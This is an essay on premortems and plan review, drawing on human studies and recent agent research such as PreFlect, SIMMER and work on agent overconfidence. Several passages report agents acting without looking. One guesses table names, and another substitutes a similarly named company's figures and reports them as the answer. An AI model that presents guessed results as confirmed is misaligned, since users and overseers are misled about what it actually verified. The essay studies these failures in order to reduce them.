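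### Lawyers predicting their own cases

*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) compared lawyers' predictions with the results of their cases. American lawyers with a case due for trial stated the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimated their chance of doing at least that well. A randomly chosen group first gave reasons why they might fail. The comparison covered 481 lawyers, about 70% of them in civil cases.

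Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues expected listing reasons to help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people answer general-knowledge questions and list reasons for and against each possible answer before judging how likely they were to be right. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe this kind of exercise as having made people's confidence more realistic.

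Giving reasons first didn't have that effect on the lawyers. The 212 who did so were 64.3% confident on average, the same as the 269 who didn't. Overall, the lawyers reached their goals in 57% of cases. Those who put their chances above 65% were overconfident, and the gap between their estimates and their results tended to grow with their confidence. Giving reasons first also made almost no difference among lawyers who were more than 60% confident, whose estimates averaged 75.7% with reasons and 76.6% without. Years of practice didn't improve calibration either.

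The one exception was among lawyers who put their chances below 45%. Those who hadn't given reasons did much better than they predicted, while those who had did about as well as they predicted. But only 27 of these lawyers had given reasons, and a premortem is meant mainly to help overconfident people.

The researchers asked the lawyers why they *might* fail but didn't tell them to assume they had failed, so this was not a full premortem. The study is therefore strong evidence that listing possible reasons for failure isn't enough to correct overconfidence, at least among lawyers, but weak evidence about what assuming failure would add. Also, eighteen of the lawyers who were asked for reasons first didn't give any.

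It is still surprising that the reasons had no effect on the lawyers' average confidence, since students in the 2010 experiment lost some confidence just from listing a plan's cons. The lawyers may have already taken the weaknesses into account after months of working on their cases. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also point out that lawyers have to appear confident to attract and keep clients. Either way, results from students judging a stranger's plan are a poor guide to how professionals judge their own work.

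### Blaming outside causes

The lawyers who gave reasons seldom mentioned themselves. Of these lawyers, 37.5% started with the facts of the case and 24.8% with the judge or jury. Only 3.2% started with the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers involved, which included the opposing lawyer.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer found a similar tendency in premortems. Their poster, *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. After setting a prediction or goal, some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagination exercise.

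The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving and warn that an exercise meant to reduce one bias may increase another.

People who imagined failure gave more outside causes than people who imagined success, even though both groups were making the same kinds of prediction, so the imagined result clearly affected the explanation. The outside causes may still be correct, since luck does decide many basketball games. Part of the gap may also come from people who imagined success giving themselves too much credit.

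Outside causes can also be worth finding if the team can prepare for them. Klein's article mentions a billion-dollar sustainability project whose premortem produced two reasons for failure: interest faded after the chief executive retired, and a government agency changed its policies. The team controlled neither event, but it could have won the support of other executives or prepared for a change of policy. However, people may write "bad luck" and stop there. A leader could ask what the team would have done differently in each case, or have everyone include one reason that concerns their own work. Either approach might counter the tendency Gandhi and colleagues found, but this needs testing.

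### Better plans

The best evidence about performance comes from an experiment at Michigan Technological University, where Veinott works. According to *Premortem light* (2016), 48 students training as military officers worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual plan review for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer overall.

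Here the teams carried out their plans, so the result doesn't rest on opinions about a document. Each team also used both methods, so differences in ability between teams don't affect the comparison. But the premortem was new to the cadets, so they may have paid more attention when using it than when using their usual method. The tasks were also short and physical, and a team could act on a concern at once.

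The torpedo experiment tested premortems on a different kind of planning, and the result was again favourable. The panel judged that the premortem teams recommended more effective changes to the plan. This is evidence that their proposals were better, but nobody built the fuse to test them.

The evidence from longer projects is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year making video games. Early in the year, each team did a premortem and then revised its plan. On average, the teams found 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams simplified their games.

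Every team in the study did a premortem, so it can't show whether the exercise helped overall. It does show that a team can identify a serious problem, write down a remedy and then not use it. Gandhi and colleagues found something similar in individuals. Participants who had done a premortem were no more likely than the others to do more research or change their predictions when given the chance.

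The three outcomes have different amounts of support. The 1989 study showed that people give more reasons when they treat an event as certain, and several experiments have found that a premortem lowers confidence, at least until people start looking for solutions. None of these experiments showed that a premortem improves calibration. The evidence that premortems improve plans is promising but comes mainly from one set of field exercises and one panel's judgement of written proposals.

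A revised plan can also be worse than the original. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants may use the exercise to weaken a strategy, or delay it in a futile effort to remove every risk. They add that a plan with very little risk may have little benefit. According to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein now teaches a variant meant to balance the risks of a plan against those of inaction.

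Miller and Rosenblum also worry that the results of a premortem, or even the fact that it took place, could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. They therefore hold their sessions quietly, with people they trust, and keep no written record. This may make people more willing to speak, but the team then has no list to return to three months later.

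## Asking an agent to assume its plan has failed

A developer can turn a premortem into a few lines of instructions to an agent. Most of Klein's procedure carries over easily, but the social part, which addresses people's worry about offending their team, doesn't apply to an agent working alone.

Treating the failure as certain might still help, though perhaps for a different reason than in people. A language model continues the text it receives, and a text that opens with a failure usually goes on to explain it. This is only a guess, but researchers can easily test it by changing only the wording.

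### A premortem for the database job

An instruction based on Klein's steps might read:

1. Write out the whole plan.
2. Assume that a month has passed and the plan has failed badly, although every command appeared to work.
3. Write down five different causes, including at least one that involves a program or person outside the plan.
4. For each cause, name something that would show now whether it is real, and go and look.
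5. Change the plan only where the evidence supports a cause. Keep the list and return to it during the job.

The second step directs the search towards latent failures, because the agent will notice anyway if a command fails outright. To imitate the silent writing in Klein's version, the harness can request several lists in separate calls, so that one doesn't influence the next.

Suppose the agent moving the 200 GB table has solved its disk space problem. It now plans to copy the rows, build the indexes, compare the totals, point the website at the new table, and delete the old table a week later. It simulates this sequence and finds that each step leaves in place what the next one needs.

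But at two o'clock every night, a program that the plan doesn't mention writes the day's refunds to the old table. The agent missed this because it simulated only its own actions. After the switch, the website reads the new table while refunds keep going to the old one. No command fails, but customers' balances are wrong, and a week later the agent deletes the only record of the missing refunds.

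In a premortem, the agent starts from the bad result and works backwards. It might write that the copy missed some rows, that part of the website still reads the old table, or that something else still writes to the old table. It can investigate all of these before it starts. If the database keeps a log of changes, the past week's entries show writes from the website and from the refund program. The agent adds a step that redirects the refund program, then simulates the new plan. (A week's log could still miss a job that runs once a month.)

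This example is invented, so it illustrates how a premortem could help but isn't evidence that it does. A checklist that included the question "What else writes to this table?" would find the same fault, probably more reliably, but someone would have to think of the question beforehand.

### "Has failed" or "might fail"

No published experiment seems to compare these two wordings on agents' plans. The nearest one is about forecasting. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions about future events and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. In the premortem prompt, the model imagined first that the event had definitely happened, then that it definitely had not, and explained each outcome. In a milder prompt, it imagined scenarios in which the event does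 or does not occur.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008 and the milder one by 0.007, but neither gain was statistically reliable. In a second study, a prompt that combined the two scored 0.004 worse than the plain request, which could also be due to chance.

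Schoenegger and colleagues didn't compare the two prompts directly, but a gap of 0.001 gives no reason to prefer either for forecasting. Checking a plan differs from forecasting because the aim is to find faults rather than produce one accurate number. Their premortem prompt also covered both success and failure.

*InvThink* (2025) uses the term "premortem reasoning" for a method in which a model lists the harms its answer could cause, works out their consequences, and writes an answer that avoids those harms. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested three small models on requests that invite breaches of professional ethics in law, medicine and finance. Other language models rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.22 with no special prompt, 2.62 with a general instruction to be safe, and 2.19 when the model listed specific harms, using a similar amount of text. Ordinary step-by-step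 reasoning left the average at 3.21, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more.

This is good evidence that naming specific dangers can change what a model does next. But the models considered harms that *could* happen, so the result doesn't show what assuming failure would add. A harmful answer is also different from a failed plan. To settle the question, an experimenter could take some plans with known faults and some sound ones, criticise each at equal length, once as a plan that could fail and once as a plan that has failed, and count the real and invented faults.

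### Learning from past failures

*Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an early method for agents that was less demanding than a premortem, because the agent never had to explain why an action might be wrong. A GPT-4 agent chose an action on a website and then completed the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be". It stored the alternatives, tried its first choice, and went back to an alternative if the first choice didn't help. On 812 web tasks, it succeeded in 23.5% after up to seven attempts, compared with 22.7% for a method that searched through many possible actions and 19.8% for one that made a plan and revised it after failing. The *Devil's Advocate* agent also revised its plan 45% less often than the search method, but it succeeded on only about seven more tasks. A stored alternative is also useful only if the agent can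 undo its first choice.

A later system, *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), requires a diagnosis. The researchers first built a list of common planning errors. They ran an agent three times on each of 100 difficult research questions and kept the 32 on which it had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A language model compared the successful and failed runs, wrote 68 diagnoses, and merged them into four types of error. The researchers dropped one type because it concerned single actions rather than plans. The other three were failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, reading sources superficially, and persisting with an unsuitable tool.

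For example, one question was about an actor who had appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and in the last six Harry Potter films. In a failed run, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but not in all six Harry Potter films. In the successful runs, it checked this condition and found Michael Gambon.

When the finished system receives a new task, it works as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan.
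2. The same language model, in a separate conversation, reads the plan, the list of errors, the available tools and a summary of what the agent has done so far. It may report at most two serious errors, and must support each with a quotation.
3. If it finds an error, it rewrites the plan, using past successes and failures of that type as examples.
4. The agent carries out the plan. If it gets stuck, it can ask for a new plan, which goes through the same criticism.

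The researchers compared PreFlect with two methods they class as looking back at mistakes. In Reflexion, an agent stores written feedback on its failures to avoid repeating them. In Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and corrects its own output. All the agents had the same tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 165 GAIA tasks, which need web searches and several steps of reasoning, and on 100 factual questions from SimpleQA.

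| Method | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.1 | 50.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 | 79 | 78 |
| Self-Refine | 49.7 | 50.9 | 78 | 81 |
| PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 | 83 | 81 |

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 96 of the GAIA tasks, while the other two methods each solved 82. It cost about 18% more to run than the plain agent. Each score comes from one attempt per task, so chance may account for part of the lead. But PreFlect also led with Gemini, and adding it to a different agent framework raised that framework's score from 50.3% to 60.6%.

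The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-4.1. Without the list of errors, the score fell from 58.2% to 50.3%. Without re-planning partway through, it fell to 51.5%, still five points above the plain agent. So criticism seems to help even without re-planning, but to add little without the list. They didn't test an agent that could re-plan but had no critic, so it isn't clear how much of the full system's gain came from re-planning alone.

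In their most detailed example, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After failing for 14 steps, it proposed retrieving a picture of the site from a web archive. The critic pointed out that the agent's tools couldn't fetch the picture, so the agent read the archived page's text instead and found the answer. The critic caught this mistake before the agent made it, but the criticism was useful partly because the agent had already made so many others.

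PreFlect's critic looks for errors that *could* cause a plan to fail, so it isn't quite a premortem, which assumes the plan has already failed. Its results support using a good list of past mistakes more strongly than they support any particular prompt wording.

### Failures that produce no error message

GAIA scores an agent's final answer, so it can't show which kinds of fault a check catches. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a test that can. In a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, a program carries out a model's cooking plan one action at a time. The program records an immediate failure whenever an action's preconditions aren't met, as when the cook tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. It also tracks things the cook might not notice, such as bacteria spreading from raw chicken to a cutting board. After the last action, it checks for latent failures,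 such as contaminated food or a stove left on.

Some latent failures are also irreversible. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt later, but a cook who cuts salad vegetables on the board that held the raw chicken can't make the salad safe afterwards.

Lu and colleagues gave six models 100 recipes, which needed about 27 actions on average, and compared three ways of prompting:

- With the plain prompt, the model wrote a plan.
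- With the checklist, it wrote a plan and then reviewed it once for errors in tracking objects, unmet preconditions, unsafe food, appliances left on, and missing steps.
- With step-by-step checking, it worked out the state of the kitchen before and after each action while writing the plan, and also considered whether the action created a hazard.

Each cell in the table lists the percentages of plans with that kind of failure under the plain prompt, the checklist and step-by-step checking, in that order.

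| Model | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 / 63 / 38 | 56 / 14 / 17 | 24 / 14 / 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 / 68 / 75 | 32 / 29 / 24 | 20 / 24 / 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 / 47 / 35 | 29 / 16 / 20 | 28 / 16 / 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 98 / 99 | 52 / 46 / 43 | 45 / 45 / 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 / 97 / 62 | 48 / 42 / 35 | 36 / 40 / 30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 / 99 / 99 | 46 / 39 / 37 | 34 / 39 / 37 |

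With the plain prompt, even the best model produced a faultless plan for only 17 of the 100 recipes. Both kinds of check helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a great deal. Step-by-step checking prevented more immediate failures than the checklist did, but slightly more of the resulting plans had latent failures. The checklist helped the other models much less, and with it Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek averaged more failures per plan. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models it didn't help may reason too poorly to criticise their own plans reliably.

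They also tested the parts of step-by-step checking separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged (1.13, compared with 1.11). Asking about hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55, and hardly affected immediate ones. This fits the database example, in which the agent could simulate every step correctly and still never consider the refund program.

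Acting and reading the results didn't replace the check. When GPT-5.4 received an update after every action, it made almost no immediate failures (0.06 per plan), but its latent failures rose to 1.98. The updates didn't reveal those failures, and the extra actions it took to recover from errors created more chances for latent failures.

An agent should expect smaller gains than these on a new job, for two reasons. Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 and Claude reason for longer with the step-by-step check than with the plain prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Not all of it can, because DeepSeek's settings didn't change and its failures still fell from 6.54 to 2.89 per plan. The bigger problem is that the prompts named the hazards that the program scored, such as raw meat, unwashed vegetables and stoves left on. An agent moving a database may have nobody to tell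 it which dangers to look for. A premortem is meant to find dangers that no one has listed, and this experiment didn't test that.

### Looking for faults and judging the chance of success

A premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking for faults makes agents' confidence more accurate. Agents wrote patches (code changes) for 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent using the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it worked. In one of the two conditions, the reviewing agent had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

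| Model | Patches that worked | Estimate, ordinary review | Estimate, bug search | Calibration error, review | Calibration error, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so zero is perfect. The bug search improved calibration for all three models, but their stated confidence was still far too high. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

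If most patches fail, an agent can improve its calibration by subtracting ten points from every estimate, even if it has learned nothing about any particular patch. This seems to be what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 12 points for patches that failed and 11 for patches that worked. A simple mathematical correction to its ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved by the bug search. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search gave them some information about individual patches, although neither difference was statistically reliable.

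In one case, a one-line patch to add a field to a website's search failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The agent looking for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that a later part of the program would still leave the field out of its output.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident with all three prompting methods it tested. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action once they have chosen it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues hadn't written the patches and were still overconfident. Agents that estimated the chance of success before anyone had written a patch were overconfident too.

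Kaddour and colleagues tried the bug search only on finished patches. The effect on plans could well be smaller, because a critic has less to examine when there is no code to read.

### Invented faults and needless revisions

An agent told that its plan has failed has to give a reason for the failure even if the plan is sound. In PreFlect, the critic found a serious error in 74% of the plans it examined. Without a critic, the agent solved nearly half of the tasks, so some of the plans judged faulty would probably have worked. Wang and colleagues didn't count these false alarms. The 74% also includes new plans that the agent made after getting stuck, which may have been worse than average.

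Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 plans are faulty. In a premortem, the agent finds the fault in 8 of them but also objects to 45 of the 90 sound plans. If it repairs half of the 8 and needlessly changes all 45 sound plans, breaking one in ten, it fixes 4 plans and spoils 4.5. It would have done slightly better without the premortem.

A model's list of reasons can also miss what matters. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times, and compared the forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. They also asked the same model to predict those questions from the scouting reports behind the forecasts. They pooled the two lists and grouped questions that meant the same thing. Only 13% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39% expected if the labels showing which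 list each question came from were shuffled at random.

The model did better when it wrote its list after reading one finished forecast. In that case, 19% of groups were shared, compared with 25% by chance. The test used forecasts by fairly small models, not plans, but the result is a reason to have an agent write its plan in full and then criticise it, rather than ask it beforehand what usually goes wrong.

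Demanding evidence for each objection should prevent many needless changes. PreFlect's critic has to quote the part of the plan it objects to, but it can still quote a sound step and misjudge it. Checking the real system is a stronger test. The database agent might suggest that the new table will garble accented letters in customers' names. It can copy a hundred such names to a scratch table and compare them with the originals, which takes seconds and changes nothing important. If the names match, it should drop the idea, because converting all the text as a precaution could damage records that were fine.

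The agent must also be allowed to report that it found no problems. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a model that turns failed runs into warnings is told to return "none" if the environment caused the failure and no action was to blame. Otherwise, it must predict what an action will lead to, using only what the agent could have foreseen at that step, and let the agent decide what to do. A premortem could word its warnings the same way. For example, the agent can check "If another program still writes to the old table, its changes will be missing from the new one", whereas "Redirect the other programs first" may send it looking for programs that don't exist.

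## Checking a plan in an unfamiliar situation

A step-by-step simulation and a premortem are both limited to what the planner already knows. In the recognition-primed model, experts use the same experience to come up with a first idea and to imagine how it would work out. If that experience doesn't fit the situation, they are likely to choose a bad plan and miss its flaws when they test it. Klein and colleagues add that experts often imagine an action's consequences when a situation is unfamiliar, so people may rely on simulation most when they have the least relevant experience to base it on.

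Suppose an agent has to copy a company's customer records into a new database. It finds something called "customers", assumes it is an ordinary table, and predicts that the copy will contain every customer. But "customers" is a view, a saved query that displays selected rows from other tables, and it leaves out anyone who has closed an account. The agent copies 38,000 rows, counts 38,000 rows in the new database, and concludes that the job worked. The check doesn't reveal the missing customers because it depends on the same mistaken assumption as the copy. If the company then deletes the old database, it loses its records of former customers.

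Nothing about this job looked new. An agent that meets an unfamiliar database system has a reason to slow down and find out more, but one that mistakes a view for a table doesn't, so it needs a routine that makes it check even when the job looks familiar.

### The pumping station fire

Of the commanders in the fireground study, those at the oil pumping station most clearly knew they were out of their depth. One Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees, a tank ruptured there and the oil caught fire in a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns. The site had no water and very little foam, which firefighters use to smother burning oil. At first nobody was clearly in command, and masks worn against the cold made it hard to tell who was who. The commander later said "our heads were like stone," and one captain remembered "blank stares" on the faces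 of some of the most able men.

Their main worry was a tank that held 96,000 barrels of oil and was burning around its rim. They thought it too dangerous to send anyone up the tank's ladder, although this had worked at earlier rim fires. Instead, two men in the bucket of a ladder truck sprayed foam from the highway. The truck was too far away, the wind broke up the foam, and the captain ordered a retreat when a nearby tank fire flared up. The next day, machine shops made a steel pipe that could hook over the tank's side to spray foam, but the heat burned the foam off. Foam from an air force base broke down too quickly.

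The pipeline company then called in specialists from a subsidiary. They climbed the tank, but their truck, already short of fuel, froze, and they failed too. Finally, two men from another company arrived at four in the morning. According to the local chiefs, they knew at once what equipment to get and where to get it. With much more foam, larger hoses and a 3,700-foot water line from a pond, the crews put the fires out over the following days.

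Klein and colleagues counted 22 decision points at this fire, and the officers' thinking looked different there from everywhere else in the study.

| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Deliberated between options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new response | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

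About 59% of the pumping station decisions were deliberated according to the study's text, but its table gives a different figure. By either figure, deliberation was far more common at the pumping station fire than at the other incidents. All nine decisions in the study that took more than five minutes also came from this fire.

Novelty probably explains part of the difference, but the officers also had more time. The researchers placed 19 of the officers' 22 decisions in the two lower categories of time pressure, compared with 42 of the 134 elsewhere. The officers also deliberated almost entirely in groups, where people have to discuss their options aloud. With evidence from only one fire, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

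Deliberation also didn't give the chiefs the knowledge they lacked. They had seen one tank rupture, so they could easily imagine another doing so, and they kept their crews far enough back that nobody was seriously hurt. But they had no way to picture whether foam would hold against that much heat and wind, and they found out by trying. The two men who succeeded had fought such fires before. (The accounts come from local officers who had quarrelled with the first outside team, so they may be unfair to it.)

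*Problem Solving of Mid-Career Army Officers* (Pounds and Fallesen, 1998), a US Army study of 82 officers working on tactical problems, found a similar change in approach. On unfamiliar problems, the officers frequently compared options by their attributes, whereas people in familiar situations typically develop a single option. The familiar and unfamiliar problems also differed in content, so familiarity may not be the only cause. The finding is about how the officers thought and doesn't show how good their solutions were.

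Most of the officers also said that identifying a specific goal was important to their thinking, but Pounds and Fallesen found very diverse goals in the interviews. They conclude that telling people to use a strategy doesn't ensure that they will use it in the same way. Similarly, an agent instructed to "identify the goal" may not find the right one.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, spent much of his career showing in experiments that intuitive judgement is often wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition was impressively right. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their joint article, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

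- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, signs that really do go with what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. A share price probably gives no public sign of where it will go, because traders would already have acted on it.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with good feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, specify that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

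Neither condition requires certainty. Poker is full of chance, but its odds are stable, so players can learn to recognise good bets. Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease.

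The conditions help explain why outside specialists could succeed at the pumping station. Burning oil tanks behave regularly enough for someone to learn how to fight them, but the local chiefs had never had the chance. In cases like this, it makes sense to look for someone who has. Long-term political forecasting is different. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the events are too complex for anyone to forecast. Another expert would not help much with such a forecast, and a planner would do better to make a plan that doesn't depend on it.

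Experts can also reach the limits of their expertise in the middle of a job. Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and that auditors may be good with accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Their example from firefighting is a skyscraper in which something has damaged the heat shielding on the structural supports. Fire crews have plenty of experience with burning buildings but not with this kind of damage, which they may not be able to see.

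According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell whether an intuition is sound from how it feels. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence can be very consistent. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away.

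The rule of simulating only when in doubt has a serious problem in unfamiliar situations, because an officer who mistakes a new situation for a familiar one may feel no doubt. Klein regards the ability to notice anomalies as a mark of expertise, but that ability also comes from experience and can't be perfect.

### Familiar patterns that mislead experts

A familiar pattern can also keep an expert from seeing a better option. In chess experiments published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players positions that could be won in two ways, by a well-known sequence or by a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the well-known sequence and missed the shorter one. The familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

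After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but the researchers recorded their eye movements and found that they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the first solution. The players were sincerely searching, but their first idea influenced where they looked. The effect was weaker in more skilled players, so experience partly protects against the problem it causes.

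This may be one reason people tend to miss the same fault when they go over a plan a second time. An agent that rereads its plan to copy "customers" could have the same weakness, although the chess experiments are not evidence that it does.

Experience from a neighbouring field can be just as misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe research on neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and found that a few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who moved from an adult ward could notice these signs in a baby but take them as evidence against infection.

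People often skip even an easy check when an answer comes to mind quickly. Kahneman and Klein's example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Roughly half the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective universities. They could all have done the addition but didn't see a need for it.

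### Agents under changed names and rules

A clean way to test how an agent handles novelty is to change a task's wording but keep its logic. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati did this in 2024 with a puzzle about stacking blocks. One version described the actions with ordinary words such as "stack", and the other used unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". Both versions stated all the rules, so a solver that worked only from the rules would have done equally well on both. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote correct plans for 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the reworded ones.

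So familiar wording helped the model a good deal. But it still solved more than half of the disguised problems, and misleading words would probably slow people down too, so the drop doesn't show that the model was only reciting. The model is also two years old, and newer ones may lose much less accuracy.

On short trick questions, the best models have nearly caught up with people. SimpleBench has more than 200 everyday reasoning questions, some worded to mislead. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The team that runs the test has crossed out its earlier statement that people beat every model.

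A model with a good average can still fail on the next small variation. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18, the share of families answered consistently was 80 percentage points below the share in which it succeeded at least once.

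The fall from about 97% to 86% is weak evidence that the best models fail because of novelty, since small error rates add up here as they do in a chain of predictions. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the variants are no harder than the original. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures may be a poor guide to how an agent that works only with text would perform.

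Like people, models seem to have trouble recognizing when a task is too hard for them. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models that accept images two sample questions of the same kind and asked them to predict how many of 100 new ones they would get right. The average prediction was 84.5% when a model had previously answered both samples correctly and 84.2% when it had got both wrong.

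The same study tested whether these predictions could identify the harder of two kinds of question. They did so in 52% of pairs, barely better than chance, and in 58% to 68% with other samples. The other models' average results identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs. A record of how models have done on a kind of task is therefore a much better guide to its risk than asking the agent how confident it is. A truly new task has no such record, which is itself a reason for care.

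### Agents that guess what they could look up

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined what agents do with data they haven't seen before. Roig read the complete records of 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten office tasks, such as creating files, analysing spreadsheets and querying a database. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all without extended reasoning. Four types of failure kept coming up:

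- The agent acted before looking. It wrote database queries using table and column names it had guessed, although it had a tool that listed the real ones.
- It filled a gap with something plausible. When DeepSeek couldn't find a company in the database, it sometimes chose another with a similar name and reported that company's figures. The right answer was zero.
- Irrelevant data misled it. One column already held the revenue from each order, but in 10 of 30 runs DeepSeek multiplied it by a price from a table that it didn't need.
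- It broke down under load. Some runs repeated the same malformed command until they ran out of turns, and others dissolved into endless repetition.

The guesses show how a familiar pattern can mislead an agent. Granite usually began by querying a table called "orders", the usual textbook name, but the table was actually called "enterprise_orders". The mistake did little harm in itself because the database returned an error, and in its successful runs Granite then looked up the real names.

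Guessing a value was worse, because an agent can catch a wrong guess afterwards only if the result looks wrong. Granite sometimes searched for the region "SW" without checking how the database wrote its regions. The query ran without an error and found nothing, so Granite reported zero orders. Since zero can be a correct answer, nothing prompted it to look again. When Llama guessed the name of an age column in a spreadsheet, its code sometimes produced an average age of 0.0. Llama usually went back and fixed the mistake, because no group of customers has an average age of zero.

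DeepSeek did better largely because it checked what it was working with before acting. In one database task, it inspected the database's structure in all 30 runs, checked the region codes before using them in 27, and succeeded in all 30. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, but in all 30 when a version of the task told it to begin by inspecting the structure.

This is strong evidence that the model failed because it didn't look, since it could already do everything else. In a harder task with six questions, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, over 240 runs of each version, when an added instruction told it to inspect the structure and to answer zero if a company was missing. Because the instruction included both parts, the gain can't be credited to inspection alone. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instruction hadn't mentioned, so DeepSeek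 apparently followed the hint about companies but didn't extend it to a similar case.

Roig didn't test the same databases with conventional names, so we can't tell from the runs how much the unusual names hurt the models' performance. The models are also old and were not reasoning at length. But stronger models also act without looking first. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounded simple, but the phone's settings or data contained something that changed the right response.

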